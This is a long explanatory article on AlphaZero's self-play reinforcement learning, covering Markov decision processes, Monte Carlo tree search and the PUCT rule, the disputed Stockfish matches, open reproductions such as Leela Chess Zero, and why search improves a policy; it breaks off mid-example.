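# AlphaZero's self-play learning and its use in decision problems with chance, constraints and catastrophic outcomes

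## What was AlphaZero built for, and what is a stochastic decision problem?

AlphaZero is a computer program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, announced it in December 2017. Its programmers gave it the rules of each game, but no human games to study and no hand-written formula for judging a position, and it started out by moving at random. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that after nine hours of training, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. After twelve hours of shogi training, it won 90 of 100 games against Elmo, the champion shogi program. The training was short but used a lot of computation, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips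 generating practice games throughout, 44 million of them for chess.

AlphaZero is general in the sense that the team used the same algorithm and almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, training a new neural network for each. But the algorithm depends on several features that these games share and most decisions outside board games lack. Someone running a reservoir or a pension fund has no opponent, cannot predict exactly what an action will lead to, and may not be able to undo the damage from a bad year. Researchers call this kind of problem a stochastic decision problem, where "stochastic" means that chance helps determine what happens.

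### A gambler with two turns left

Suppose a gambler has 2 units of money and two turns left. On each turn she picks one of two bets. The safe bet wins 1 unit with probability 0.8 and otherwise changes nothing. The risky bet wins 4 units or loses 2, each with probability 0.5. If she runs out of money, she has to stop.

A stochastic decision problem is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes repeated decisions. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the rewards, and a discount factor. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and collecting rewards.

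A state holds everything about the present that affects what can happen next. Here that means the player's money and the number of turns left, because the better bet depends on both. The Markov property requires that the next state depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the player got there. In chess, the arrangement of the pieces alone doesn't meet this requirement, because the rules on repeated positions refer to earlier moves. AlphaZero's network therefore receives the last eight positions, along with counters for repetitions and for moves without progress.

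The actions are the two bets, and the reward is the change in her money on each turn. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state; "always bet safe" is a simple one. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the process ends at the next step. The gambler has only two turns, so γ can be 1.

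The value of a state is the expected return from it under a given policy, averaged over all the ways chance could go. We can find the best policy by working backwards from the last turn. There, the risky bet is worth ½ × 4 − ½ × 2 = 1 unit on average and the safe bet 0.8, so she should take the risk. On the first turn, the safe bet earns 0.8 and leaves her a second turn worth 1, for a total of 1.8. The risky bet is worth ½ × (4 + 1) + ½ × (−2 + 0) = 1.5, because if she loses the toss, she also loses her second turn. She should therefore play safe first and risky second. A gambler who looked only one turn ahead would take the risky bet first and earn 0.3 units less on average.

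The same backward step works for any MDP small enough to list in full. If the agent always picks the best action, the value of a state satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr],$$

a form of the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The sum runs over the states that chance might produce.

The best policy still leaves the gambler with nothing one time in ten, when the safe bet fails and the coin then falls the wrong way. Playing safe twice never ruins her and earns 1.6 on average. Value is an average that counts ruin only as a loss of 2 units. If ruin is worse than that for her, better calculation will not help. She has to change the rewards or set a separate limit on the probability of ruin, called a chance constraint.

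When the full table of probabilities is too big to write out, a simulator can replace it. A simulator is a program that takes a state and an action and returns a next state and a reward. For the gambler, it would be a few lines of code and a random number generator. One can then simulate thousands of futures and average the results. Murphy notes that the transition probabilities are usually unknown, in which case nobody can write an exact simulator and the agent has to learn from experience.

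### What the board games supply

Chess and Go are unusually easy cases of the same formalism. As Plaat points out, every transition probability equals 1 and there is no discounting.

| | Chess, shogi and Go | A typical stochastic problem with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Exact, and available to the program | Often unknown, or estimated from data |
| Chance | None: a move leads to one position | An action can lead to many different states |
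| Information | Both players see the whole board | Measurements may be partial or noisy |
| Players | Two, with opposite interests | One, facing an indifferent environment |
| Result | Win, draw or loss at the end | Rewards of any size, at any time |
| Failure while learning | Costs some computing time | Can cost money, equipment or lives |

AlphaZero descends from the Go program AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, describes the approach as "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information", meaning games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and neither side hides anything. The paper also lists the knowledge that someone would have to replace to move the program to another game, and the first item is perfect knowledge of the rules.

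That item probably matters most, because AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out which position follows a move, to tell when a game is over, and to score the result. During training it ran 800 simulations for every move of those 44 million chess games. If the rules had been slightly wrong, the network would have learned to play a slightly different game very well.

The bounded result also matters in training, though less obviously. The network learns to predict good moves and the result at once, and the AlphaGo Zero team gave the two errors equal weight because results are always −1 or +1. The gambler's money has no such natural scale. Counting it in cents instead of dollars changes the balance between the two errors, although the problem is the same.

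Chance mainly increases the number of possibilities a program must consider when it looks ahead. In backgammon there are 21 distinct rolls of the dice and about 20 legal moves for each, which gives several hundred possibilities per turn, against 30 to 40 in chess. These figures come from *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995), which describes a backgammon program that taught itself to play. The paper also raises the problem in the last row of the table. A game-playing program can generate as many practice games as it needs, but a program that trades in a financial market may have only a fixed stock of past prices to learn from.

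A problem can lack one of the properties in the table and still have the others. Backgammon has dice, but it also has exact rules, two opposed players and a bounded result. Sudoku has one player and no randomness. How much of AlphaZero still applies depends on which property is missing.

### Monte Carlo tree search without neural networks

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method older than the program. Chess engines had for decades used minimax, a procedure that looks at the possible replies to a certain depth, scores the positions at that depth with a hand-written formula, and assumes that each side will choose its best line. This was hard to apply to Go, where a typical position has around 200 legal moves and nobody had found a quick formula that scored positions well. In 1993 a physicist, Brügmann, wrote a much cruder program that played random moves to the end of the game,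 many times over, and chose the first move with the best average result. By Plaat's account it played better than random but did not play great Go, and for about ten years little came of the idea. In 2006 Rémi Coulom created MCTS by combining random games with a tree that grows as the search runs.

The search starts from the current position, the root of the tree, and repeats one pass, a simulation, perhaps several thousand times. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of later uses of the method, divides a simulation into four phases:

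1. Selection. Starting at the root, follow moves down the tree, choosing at each position by a fixed rule, until reaching the edge of what the tree already contains.
2. Expansion. Add a new position there.
3. Evaluation. Estimate how good the new position is. In plain MCTS this means playing random moves from it until the game ends and noting who won.
4. Backpropagation, or backing up. Return along the same path to the root, adding one visit to each position and, where the result was good for the player who moved there, one win.

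Nearly all the cleverness is in the selection rule. It has to spend most simulations on moves that look good without dropping a move that was merely unlucky early on. The classic answer, from Kocsis and Szepesvári in 2006, is UCT (upper confidence bounds for trees). For each move *j* it computes

$$\mathrm{UCT}(j) = \frac{w_j}{n_j} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_j}}$$

and follows the move with the highest score. Here *w* is the number of wins after the move, *n* with the subscript is the number of times the search has tried it, plain *n* is the number of visits to the position above, and *C* is a constant that the programmer sets. The first term is the win rate. The second is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected.

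Suppose there are two moves, A and B, with *C* = 1, and the search has tried each once. A won and B lost. A now scores 1 + 0.83 and B only 0.83, so the next simulation goes to A. If A keeps winning, its bonus shrinks with every visit while B's slowly grows. After nine straight wins, A scores 1.51 and B 1.52, so the eleventh simulation tries B again despite its earlier loss.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest win rate, because a high win rate from only a few games is unreliable. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that with UCT the averages converge on the minimax value as the best moves take up more and more of the visits, but this can take a long time. Plain MCTS transformed computer Go, but in chess, where a single overlooked reply can lose the game, programs that used it remained much weaker than conventional engines.

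No step in the procedure needs an opponent. The gambler could run it too, with the simulator tossing the coin, and averaging suits her problem well because the value she wants is itself an average. AlphaZero keeps the four phases but replaces the random game with a neural network's estimate. It also uses a different selection rule, PUCT, which takes into account the network's predictions of which moves are worth exploring.

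### From backgammon to AlphaZero

Learning by self-play, in which the current system plays both sides of its own training games, also came before AlphaZero. Its first great success was in backgammon, a game of chance, with TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro of IBM built in the early 1990s. TD-Gammon's neural network estimated the expected result of a position, and the program played whichever legal move led to the highest estimate. After each move, a learning rule shifted the earlier estimates towards the newer one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. The network started from random weights and played so badly that its first games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. After 200,000 games, a version given only the raw board played as well as Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert games. Adding hand-designed features of the position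 made TD-Gammon much stronger than that program, and a later version lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

Tesauro thought the dice had helped his backgammon program learn, even though they made it harder to look ahead. They pushed the program into a wide range of positions, ensured that even terrible play eventually finished a game, and made the value change smoothly from one position to the next. Without dice, he warned, a self-taught program might explore only a small part of the game and settle on a bad strategy that happened to work against itself, so it would need another source of noise. AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's move probabilities at the root of each search.

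AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, combined learned networks with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). One network proposed moves, and another estimated who would win. The move network first learned to imitate human experts, then improved through self-play. MCTS used both networks, along with fast random games. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016.

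AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017, with one network instead of two, no random games in the search and no human examples. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), described it as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". There is decent evidence for this claim. The team also trained a network of the same design on expert games. That network predicted human professionals' moves better than the self-taught one did, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol.

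The researchers made AlphaZero mostly by removing parts of AlphaGo Zero. They dropped the tricks that exploited the symmetry of the Go board, which chess and shogi do not have. AlphaGo Zero predicted the probability of winning, which is enough for a game without draws. Chess has draws, so they also changed the network to predict the expected outcome, counting a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. This is the same kind of value as the gambler's, except that it cannot exceed 1.

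## How does AlphaZero learn from games against itself?

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. During a game, the search uses the network's predictions to choose moves. Afterwards, the network trains on those moves and on the result of the game. Training can start from random weights because even players who move at random sometimes checkmate each other, and those few results are enough for the network to begin to distinguish good positions from bad ones.

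### A network with two outputs

For a position *s*, the network returns a pair,

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s),$$

where θ stands for its weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. The first output, **p**, is a list of probabilities, one for each move, which the search uses as its priors. The second, *v*, is a single number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is.

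In chess, the network takes the position as 119 grids of 8 × 8 squares. For each of the last eight positions, one grid marks the player's own pawns, another the player's knights, and so on for both sides. Seven more grids hold facts such as castling rights and the number of moves played. The network's move probabilities also come out as grids, one for each of 73 ways a piece can leave its square, which makes 4,672 moves in all. Usually only 30 or 40 of them are legal, so the program sets the rest to zero and rescales what remains. When Silver and colleagues replaced the output grids with a plain list of moves, the program trained slightly more slowly but ended up almost exactly as strong.

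The network is convolutional, so it applies the same small pattern detectors at every square. This suits Go, where a group of stones means much the same thing anywhere on the board. It seems a worse fit for chess, because a pawn's options depend on its rank and a queen can cross the board in one move. AlphaZero still uses the design for chess, shogi and Go.

The first AlphaGo used separate networks for moves and values. While developing AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues compared this design with a single network on the same set of games. The single network predicted moves slightly less accurately but judged positions better, and it made the program about 600 Elo points stronger. (Elo is the rating scale used in chess, on which a 200-point lead means scoring about 75%.) Silver and colleagues attributed part of the gain to speed, but more of it to the two tasks pushing the network towards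 a description of the position that serves both.

### One simulation, step by step

For every move in the tree, the program stores the prior *P*, the number of visits *N*, the total *W* of the values found after that move, and the average *Q* = *W*/*N*. Each simulation starts at the root and, at every position it passes through, follows the move with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

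This is the PUCT rule. The sum under the root is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and the constant *c* sets how much the search explores. As in UCT, the score is an average plus a bonus that shrinks as a move collects visits, but the bonus now depends on the prior. PUCT can therefore leave a move untried for hundreds of simulations if the network gave it a very low probability, whereas UCT has to try every move once before it can compare them. This matters in Go, where a typical position has about 200 legal moves.

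Suppose a position has three legal moves, the search has visited them 16 times in total, and *c* is 1.25. The square root of 16 is 4, so the scores are:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.25 × 0.6 × 4 / 11 = 0.27 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.3 | 1.25 × 0.3 × 4 / 6 = 0.25 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.25 × 0.1 × 4 / 2 = 0.25 | 0.05 |

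The simulation follows B, although the network gave A twice B's probability. C gets as large a bonus as B because the search has tried C only once, but its poor average keeps it last.

If this simulation returns a value of −0.3, B's average drops from 0.3 to 0.2 and its score drops to 0.42, which is still above A's 0.38. If the next simulation also returns −0.3, B's score falls to 0.33 while A's rises to 0.39, so the search switches back to A.

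A move that the search has never tried has no average, so AlphaGo Zero starts it at 0, the value of an even game. In a losing position, where the moves tried so far might average −0.8, every untried move looks better than the tried ones, and the search divides its effort among many moves. In a winning position, it rarely tries new moves. *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023), a free framework for building such programs, uses a different starting value in board games. It adds up the averages of the moves already tried and divides by one more than their number.

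The value of *c* also grows during a search. *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero* (erenon, 2018) reproduces DeepMind's published pseudocode, a readable outline of the program, in which *c* is 1.25 plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of visits. That term is only 0.04 after the 800 simulations of a training search, but after a million visits it brings *c* to about 5.2, so the bonus counts for much more in a long search than in training.

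A simulation ends when it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates the position once, and the program adds it to the tree with its legal moves and their priors. The program then passes the value *v* back up the path. If the game is over at that position, it passes back the actual result instead.

As the value is passed back up the search tree, its sign changes at every turn, because *v* measures how good a position is for the player to move, and whatever is good for one side is bad for the other. Suppose White makes a move, Black replies, and the network gives the resulting position, with White to move, a value of 0.4. The program adds +0.4 to the total for White's move and −0.4 to the total for Black's reply. Each *Q* is therefore from the point of view of the player choosing the move, so the search can use the same rule of taking the highest score for both sides.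 When it simulates Black's choices, it favours the replies that are worst for White.

### From visit counts to a move

After 800 simulations, the program turns the visit counts at the root into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/\tau}}.$$

The number τ is the temperature. At τ = 1, the probabilities are proportional to the visit counts. As τ approaches 0, all the probability goes to the most visited move.

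If the search in the example stopped after its first 16 visits, π would be 0.63 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.06 for C, close to the priors. If it ran to 800 visits and the three average values stayed the same, B would have about 700 visits, A about 100 and C about six, so B's probability would rise from 0.3 to about 0.87. The search usually improves on the network's probabilities because it examines the positions that could follow each move. The improvement can be large. The fully trained AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 when it searched for five seconds a move, but only 3,055 when it played the move to which its network gave the highest probability. The second rating is slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui.

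For the first 30 moves of a training game, AlphaZero's pseudocode sets the temperature to 1 and draws each move at random from π, so that the games differ from one another. After that, it plays the most visited move. In matches against other programs, the preprint version played the most visited move from the start.

Random draws alone would not be enough. If the network gives a good move a probability near zero, the search hardly visits it, π stays near zero, and training confirms the mistake. To break this circle, the program mixes noise into the priors at the root of each search in self-play:

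$$P(a) = 0.75\,p_a + 0.25\,\eta_a.$$

Here η is a random list of positive numbers that add up to 1, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. Its parameter is 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, because the team used smaller values for games that typically have more legal moves. These small values concentrate most of the noise on a few moves. If C received 0.8 of the noise, its prior would rise from 0.1 to 0.275. The search would then give C some extra visits and, if the move is bad, return to other moves with little computation wasted. If the move is good, its visits accumulate and the network learns to give it a higher prior next time.

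### Training on the finished games

From each position in a finished game, the program stores the position itself, the search probabilities π, and the result *z*, which is +1, 0 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions were:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

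The first term is the squared difference between the predicted and actual results. If the network estimated 0.1, the term is 0.81 after a win, 0.01 after a draw and 1.21 after a loss. One game is weak evidence about a position because either side may have blundered later, but the blunders average out over millions of games.

The second term compares the network's move probabilities with those of the search, and it is smallest when the two are equal. With priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and search probabilities of 0.12, 0.87 and 0.01 after the 800 visits in the example, the term is 1.13. If the network learned to match the search exactly, the term would fall to 0.42. It can reach zero only if the search puts all its visits on one move.

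The third term penalises large weights, which helps stop the network from memorising its training games. Here *c* is a different and much smaller constant, 0.0001 in the pseudocode.

Self-play and training run at the same time on separate machines. According to their 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 first-generation TPUs (tensor processing units, which Google designed for neural networks) to play the games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. Training took 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions in total. According to the pseudocode, the program picks these positions at random from the latest million games. Since the chess run produced 44 million games in nine hours, a game stayed in use for about twelve minutes on average before newer ones replaced it. Every 1,000 steps, the program saves the network, and the self-play machines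 switch to the new version.

In the preprint, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish in chess after four hours, or 300,000 training steps, and Elmo in shogi in less than two hours. These times depend as much on the hardware as on the algorithm, since four hours of play on 5,000 chips amounts to more than two years on a single chip.

### What changed from AlphaGo Zero

AlphaZero drops AlphaGo Zero's symmetry tricks and predicts expected results instead of winning chances. It also drops the test that a new network had to pass before it could generate training games. Every 1,000 training steps, AlphaGo Zero's latest network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero always uses the latest network for self-play, so in principle a bad update could spoil the training data for the next one.

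Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in the full AlphaZero paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (*Science*, December 2018), that separate training runs all reached similar strength.

The team also stopped tuning the search for each game and reused the settings that an automatic optimiser had chosen for AlphaGo Zero. Only the amount of root noise and, in the *Science* version, the schedule for reducing the training step size differed between games. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per training move, where AlphaGo Zero had used 1,600.

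Go offers a direct test of whether this generality made AlphaZero weaker. In the preprint, AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40. However, AlphaZero had played 21 million training games and its opponent only 4.9 million. The opponent's training games used twice as many simulations per move. In *Science*, both programs trained for 700,000 steps. AlphaGo Zero rotated and reflected each position to get eight training examples from it. AlphaZero did not, but it still won 61% of the games.

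### The match against Stockfish and the objections to it

In the 2017 chess match against Stockfish, AlphaZero ran on one machine with four TPUs and examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero won 25 and drew 25 of its 50 games as White, and won three and drew 47 of its 50 games as Black.

Silver and colleagues gave two reasons why AlphaZero could beat Stockfish while looking at nearly 900 times fewer positions. First, its network directs the search to the most promising lines. Second, AlphaZero averages its evaluations over many positions, so its errors tend to cancel out. Stockfish used alpha-beta search, an efficient form of minimax that skips lines that cannot affect the result. Minimax passes the single best value up the tree, even when that value is best only because of a large evaluation mistake. This would help explain why programmers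 had previously failed to make neural networks work well with alpha-beta search in chess, though the paper did not test this explanation separately.

The match itself drew objections almost at once. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, a report for the website Chess.com, printed a long comment by Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. Romstad found the result "not particularly meaningful" because of how DeepMind had set Stockfish up:

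- Each program had exactly one minute per move. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into recognising critical moments and spending more time on them, and a fixed time per move made that work useless.
- The version of Stockfish was a year old.
- It ran with far more search threads than anyone had properly tested, and its hash tables, where a program stores positions it has already analysed, were much too small for that number. DeepMind had given it 64 threads and one gigabyte.

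He expected many more draws under normal conditions. He called the "4 hours of learning" highly misleading given the hardware behind it, and described the match as a comparison of "apples to orangutans", since one program ran on ordinary computers and the other on chips that nobody could buy.

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players, said that AlphaZero was basically using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on what would be his laptop. That was wrong about the match, in which AlphaZero ran on a single machine, but it is a fair description of the training. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) pointed out that DeepMind had not released the code of any of its game-playing programs, so nobody outside the company could check the results.

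DeepMind replied with a much larger match in the *Science* paper. AlphaZero and Stockfish played 1,000 games with three hours each per game plus 15 seconds per move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main competition for chess programs, and was again the version that had won the championship in 2016. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest.

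As Romstad had expected, the share of draws rose, from 72% to 84%. AlphaZero's score fell from 64% to 57%, and its lead from about 100 Elo points to about 50. AlphaZero still won, but the conditions of the first match seem to have roughly doubled its lead.

To test whether AlphaZero's advantage depended on the match conditions, Silver and colleagues also played it against the newest development version of Stockfish, from January 2018, and against a version with a strong opening book. AlphaZero won both matches by a large margin. It also won matches that started from common human openings and from the openings used in the 2016 championship. It beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, while searching about one ten-thousandth as many positions. In shogi, it won 91% of its games against Elmo.

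The hardware used by AlphaZero and Stockfish can't be compared exactly, because each program was designed for a different kind of chip. *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the paper (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), compared the speed of one first-generation TPU to that of a Titan V, a graphics card on general sale. By that measure, AlphaZero ran on the equivalent of four good graphics cards, while Stockfish ran on a large server.

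DeepMind ran all of these games itself, and it published pseudocode with the paper rather than the program. OpenSpiel, a collection of game-playing software that DeepMind hosts, includes a version of AlphaZero, but even that comes with a warning that it is a re-implementation. It can handle games like Connect Four, though its developers did not design it to reach superhuman strength in chess or Go. The best check on DeepMind's results therefore came from people who rebuilt the method themselves.

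### Open reproductions, and chess engines in 2026

Romstad had wondered whether an open-source project using volunteers' computers could do what DeepMind had done. Leela Chess Zero, which started in 2018, did so, learning only from games against itself. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero* reports on an early match against a grandmaster in which it already played extremely well. By February 2019 it had reached the TCEC final, where it lost to Stockfish by a single game, with 9 wins, 10 losses and 81 draws. This is strong independent evidence for the method, because a group without Google's resources had followed the published description and almost caught up with the best conventional engine, which had itself improved since AlphaZero's match.

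However, Leela has not permanently overtaken Stockfish. It lost eleven TCEC finals to Stockfish between 2019 and 2025, according to the table of past finals in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. In the last of these, Stockfish scored 57.5 points out of 100 (Chessdom, *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*). Leela has done better in some shorter events. At TCEC Swiss 7, it won nine of its eleven matches and finished a point ahead of Stockfish 17 (Chessdom, *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7*).

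Leela did not reach the final of the championship that ended in April 2026. Stockfish beat a newcomer, Reckless, 59 points to 41 to win its twelfth title in a row.

Stockfish now also judges positions with a neural network, one small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor, but it still searches with alpha-beta. Stockfish (2026), the September announcement of version 19, reports a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18 and credits part of it to an improved network. The *Science* paper had suggested that AlphaZero's success called into question the belief that alpha-beta was inherently better for chess. Eight years later, the strongest chess program uses a neural network with alpha-beta rather than with Monte Carlo tree search. Neural networks and alpha-beta had not been combined successfully before 2017.

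In Go, the AlphaZero method has had no such rival. Wu and colleagues list several open programs that use it, including KataGo, Leela Zero and Facebook's ELF OpenGo. Because anyone can download and examine KataGo, researchers were later able to find some surprising weaknesses in it. In their own experiments on small-board Go and Othello, Wu and colleagues found that more simulations generally led to stronger play. With the same total number of simulations, a program that started with very few per move and increased the number later in training became much stronger than one that used the same number throughout.

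## Why does the search improve the policy, and when does it not?

AlphaZero trains its network to copy the search's choices, so training works only if the search usually chooses better moves than the network does on its own. In Go, AlphaGo Zero was more than 2,000 Elo points stronger with search than without it. Policy iteration, a method for solving MDPs that is decades older than AlphaZero, explains why search helps and when it can fail to.

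### Policy iteration

Policy iteration alternates between policy evaluation, which computes the value of the current policy, and policy improvement, which shifts the policy in every state towards actions that do better than its current average. Policy improvement needs the action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the policy π.

Suppose the gambler with two turns left always takes the risky bet. Playing safe on the first turn and then following her old policy is worth more than taking the risky bet twice, so the improvement step switches her first bet to the safe one. Another round yields no further improvement, so her new policy is the best one.

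In general, a new policy π′ is at least as good as π in every state if

$$\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a) \;\ge\; V^{\pi}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

The left side is the value of following the new policy for one turn and the old one from then on. If that one turn never lowers the value, a second turn of the new policy doesn't either, because the same inequality holds in every possible next state. Repeating the argument replaces the old policy with the new one, turn by turn.

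In AlphaZero, the search is the improvement step. Training stores the improvement in the network, and the network's value output replaces policy evaluation by estimating how good the improved policy is. The process is approximate because the search tries only some moves and relies on estimated values, and the network copies the search imperfectly. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) describes it as approximate policy iteration with a larger improvement step, since a tree search looks several moves ahead and the classical method looks only one.

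### Expert iteration

DeepMind was not alone in finding this loop. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed it independently at University College London and called it expert iteration. The network is the "apprentice" and the tree search is the "expert":

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
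2. The expert searches from each position and records its choice of move.
3. A new apprentice trains to imitate those choices.
4. The expert uses the new apprentice to guide its next searches.

Their experiments on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with stones, measured the imitation and the improvement separately. They first trained a network to imitate a plain Monte Carlo tree search with 10,000 simulations per move. Without any search, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. They then used this network to guide the search, and the guided search won 97% of games against the plain one. A plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. Imitation therefore lost almost no playing strength, and adding search to the trained network increased it a lot. The loop needs both to keep improving.

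The experiments also support training on the visit counts instead of only the move the search chose. Networks that learned from each target predicted the search's move about equally well, with errors of 47.7% and 47.0%, but the one that learned from visit counts was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are almost equally good, the search splits its visits between them, so a network that confuses them is penalized only slightly, and training can focus on the positions where the choice matters.

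The final program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both used 10,000 simulations per move. A newer MoHex was about 250 Elo points stronger on a larger board, but Anthony and colleagues could not obtain it for testing. They defined expert iteration for a single-agent MDP and extended it to games by learning a policy for each player.

### What the visit counts approximate

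The search picks one move at a time with the PUCT rule and never chooses probabilities, so it is not obvious why its visit counts should make a good policy. Grill, Altché and colleagues showed in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) that these choices approximately solve a well-defined optimisation problem.

Write *p*(*a*) for the prior, *q*(*a*) for the average value that the search has found, *n*(*a*) for the visits to an action, *N* for the total visits and |*A*| for the number of actions. To avoid dividing by zero, count one extra visit for every action, so that its share of the visits is

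$$\hat\pi(a) = \frac{1+n(a)}{|A|+N}.$$

The PUCT score then becomes

$$q(a) + \lambda_N\,\frac{p(a)}{\hat\pi(a)}, \qquad \lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}.$$

If an action's share of visits falls behind, its score rises until the search picks it, and each new visit lowers the score again. The search therefore pushes the scores of all the actions towards a common level, α. Setting every score equal to α gives the shares at which the search would settle:

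$$\bar\pi(a) = \lambda_N\,\frac{p(a)}{\alpha - q(a)},$$

where α takes whatever value makes the shares add up to 1. This is also the exact solution of

$$\bar\pi = \arg\max_{y}\;\Bigl[\sum_a q(a)\,y(a) \;-\; \lambda_N \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{y(a)}\Bigr],$$

where *y* ranges over all possible policies for that position. The first sum is the expected value of *y*. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *y* has moved away from the prior, and λ sets the price of moving. Researchers call this regularised policy optimisation. Several learning algorithms that use no search solve similar problems, but the inventors of AlphaZero's rule had designed it by hand, without starting from that theory.

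The formula implies that the search improves the policy. The prior is itself a candidate for *y* and has no penalty. The best *y* must score at least as well after its penalty, so its expected value can't be lower than the prior's if the values *q* are right.

For the three moves A, B and C from the PUCT example, with their average values held fixed at 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, the policies compare as follows:

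| Policy | A | B | C | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's prior | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Visit counts after 16 visits | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Exact solution after 16 visits | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Exact solution after 800 visits | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

Between 16 and 800 visits, λ falls from 0.26 to 0.04, so the search relies less on the prior and more on the values it has found. After 800 visits, the visit counts match the exact solution almost perfectly. After 16, they still favour A, although the search has already found that B is better.

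Grill and colleagues proved that, if the exact solution stays fixed during a search with |*A*| actions and *N* visits, no action's share of the visits differs from its share in the exact solution by more than (|*A*| − 1)/(|*A*| + *N*). For three moves and 800 visits, that is 0.0025. For the 362 possible moves at the start of a game of Go, with the same number of visits, it is 0.31, which guarantees very little. The bound is a worst case, but it shows that the number of visits has to be judged relative to the number of actions.

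Short searches have a further problem. Visit counts are whole numbers, so five simulations can express only a few different policies.

Grill and colleagues tested how much this matters in a scaled-down version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches with a learned model instead of the game's rules. They replaced the visit counts with the exact solution when choosing real actions, when choosing actions inside the tree, and in the training target. With five simulations per move on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the new version learned faster and scored much higher, mostly because of the better training target. The two versions reached similar scores from about 24 simulations upwards, although the settings had been tuned for the original.

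### How two simulations can make a policy worse

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which the search makes the policy worse. The example has three actions, with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true values of 0, 0 and 1. An agent that drew its action from the prior would earn 0.2 on average.

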